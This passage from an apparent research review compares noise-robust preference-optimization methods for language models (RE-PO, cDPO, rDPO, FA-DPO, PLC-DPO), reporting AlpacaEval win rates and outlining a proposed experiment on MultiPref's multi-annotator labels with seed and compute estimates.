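One of the three DPO models is the reference itself. If it counts as tied with itself, the other two won only about 37% of Vicuna comparisons on average, though they differed from it only in the seed. That gap from 50% is larger than most of the differences between methods in this section. PLC-DPO's and ROPO's leads over DPO on the two larger prompt sets are too big for the seed to explain, but the differences between PLC-DPO and ROPO on those sets are small. The seed test didn't include cDPO or rDPO.

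### RE-PO's own results

*RE-PO* compares its method with both uniform corrections by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts and measuring win rates on AlpacaEval 2. RE-DPO is RE-PO with the DPO loss. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate, followed by the unadjusted one.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% / 28.6% | 40.8% / 42.9% |
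| DPO with label smoothing (cDPO) | 29.7% / 27.5% | 41.3% / 42.6% |
| rDPO | 28.1% / 29.1% | 37.3% / 35.4% |
| RE-DPO | 35.5% / 33.0% | 44.1% / 46.2% |

RE-DPO's length-adjusted win rate was higher than that of the best uniform option by 5.8 points for Mistral and 2.8 for Llama. The paper also compared RE-PO with label smoothing on three other losses, IPO, SimPO and CPO. Across the four losses, including DPO, and the two models, RE-PO had the higher length-adjusted win rate in six of eight cases. Label smoothing did better in the other two, CPO on Mistral and SimPO on Llama.

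These gains don't show that instance-dependent noise models work better, because RE-PO and cDPO both used a single flip rate here. They used it differently, with RE-PO giving little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions and cDPO giving them a lot. FA-DPO also gives such labels little weight, so it could beat cDPO even if its pair-specific flip probabilities didn't help.

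The size of the Mistral gain depends on tuning. *RE-PO* reports results for seven other combinations of starting reliability and update speed, with length-adjusted win rates from 30.1% to 33.4%. Their average, 31.3%, is 1.6 points above cDPO, compared with 5.8 points for the best setting. That setting was chosen using the same benchmark used for the main results.

RE-PO's improvement also did not appear consistently in PLC-DPO's experiments, where RE-PO averaged 44.0% against DPO on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-7B, 51.2% with Llama-3-8B and 48.9% with Mistral-7B. One possible reason is that the two papers used different starting models and response pairs. Another is that PLC-DPO's experiments set $\beta$ to 0.01, which may keep the implicit margins so small that RE-PO behaves much like cDPO.

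### People who labelled the same pairs

The most relevant experiment in *RE-PO* uses MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labelled each pair. RE-PO learnt a separate reliability for each annotator. Most estimates were high, but some annotators had much lower ones, and this low group remained when the starting reliability varied from 0.80 to 0.99. An annotator in the low group might be careless or have unusual tastes.

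With these labels, RE-DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 31.8% for Mistral and 41.1% for Llama, compared with 28.8% and 36.7% for DPO. With a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, RE-DPO led by similar margins of 2.7 and 4.1 points.

This is good evidence that RE-DPO can improve on DPO with human labels. But DPO was the only baseline, with no comparison to cDPO, rDPO, or a version of RE-PO that uses one reliability for all annotators. The gains on data without annotator identities suggest that this last version might have done just as well.

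Other experiments on human labels have different limitations. Without added flips, Dr. DPO was more accurate than rDPO on HH-RLHF, and ROPO beat both uniform corrections, cDPO and rDPO, on summaries. But Dr. DPO and ROPO reweight labels by the model's margin and don't estimate how error rates vary. UNM-DPO's learned scale helped on HelpSteer3, but that study didn't include either uniform correction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* tested both uniform corrections on human-labelled summaries and dialogues, but flipped at least 20% of the labels in every run.

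### The missing experiment

MultiPref could support a direct test. It has 10,461 pairs, each with several human labels and a record of who gave them. An experimenter could set aside about 8,000 pairs for training and draw one person's label for each, leaving out ties. The training set would then have one label per pair, as is usual, including the errors people actually made. The experimenter would hold back the remaining labels for later checks.

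The experimenter would then train nine versions of the same model:

- DPO, cDPO and rDPO, with zero among the candidate flip rates for the last two.
- FA-DPO with no features, so that it learns one flip rate for the whole dataset.
- FA-DPO with all its features.
- FA-DPO with the features shuffled between pairs.
- RE-PO with one reliability for everybody, and RE-PO with one for each annotator.
- DPO trained on the majority vote of all the labels, to show how much cleaner labels could help.

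The most important comparison is between FA-DPO with and without its features. Both versions use the same loss, warm-up and alternating updates, so any difference in their results would come from letting the flip probability vary. The shuffled version tests whether the particular features matter or any variation in the flip probability would work as well. The two versions of RE-PO allow the same kind of comparison for annotators.

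The hidden labels would test whether each model can predict how other people vote. But they can't be used to distinguish flipped labels from close preferences, so the experiment also needs some trusted judgments. Experts with plenty of time and reference materials could judge 500 randomly chosen training pairs, marking a pair as a tie when neither response is better. The experimenter could then check whether labels with high estimated flip probabilities are wrong more often. A sample of 500 is large enough to distinguish a 20% error rate in the half with higher estimates from a 10% rate in the other half.

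To measure win rates, new human judges should compare the models' answers without knowing which method produced them. Automated judges could cover more prompts if they agreed with the human judges on a shared sample.

In *PLC-DPO*, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of about 3 points across seeds on the two larger sets of prompts. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 16 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, or about 6 for a 5-point difference.

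Nine methods with 16 seeds each make 144 training runs. *PLC-DPO* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours to train on roughly 64,000 pairs using two workstation GPUs. At that speed, a run on 8,000 pairs takes about an hour, so all 144 take about six days, not counting tuning.
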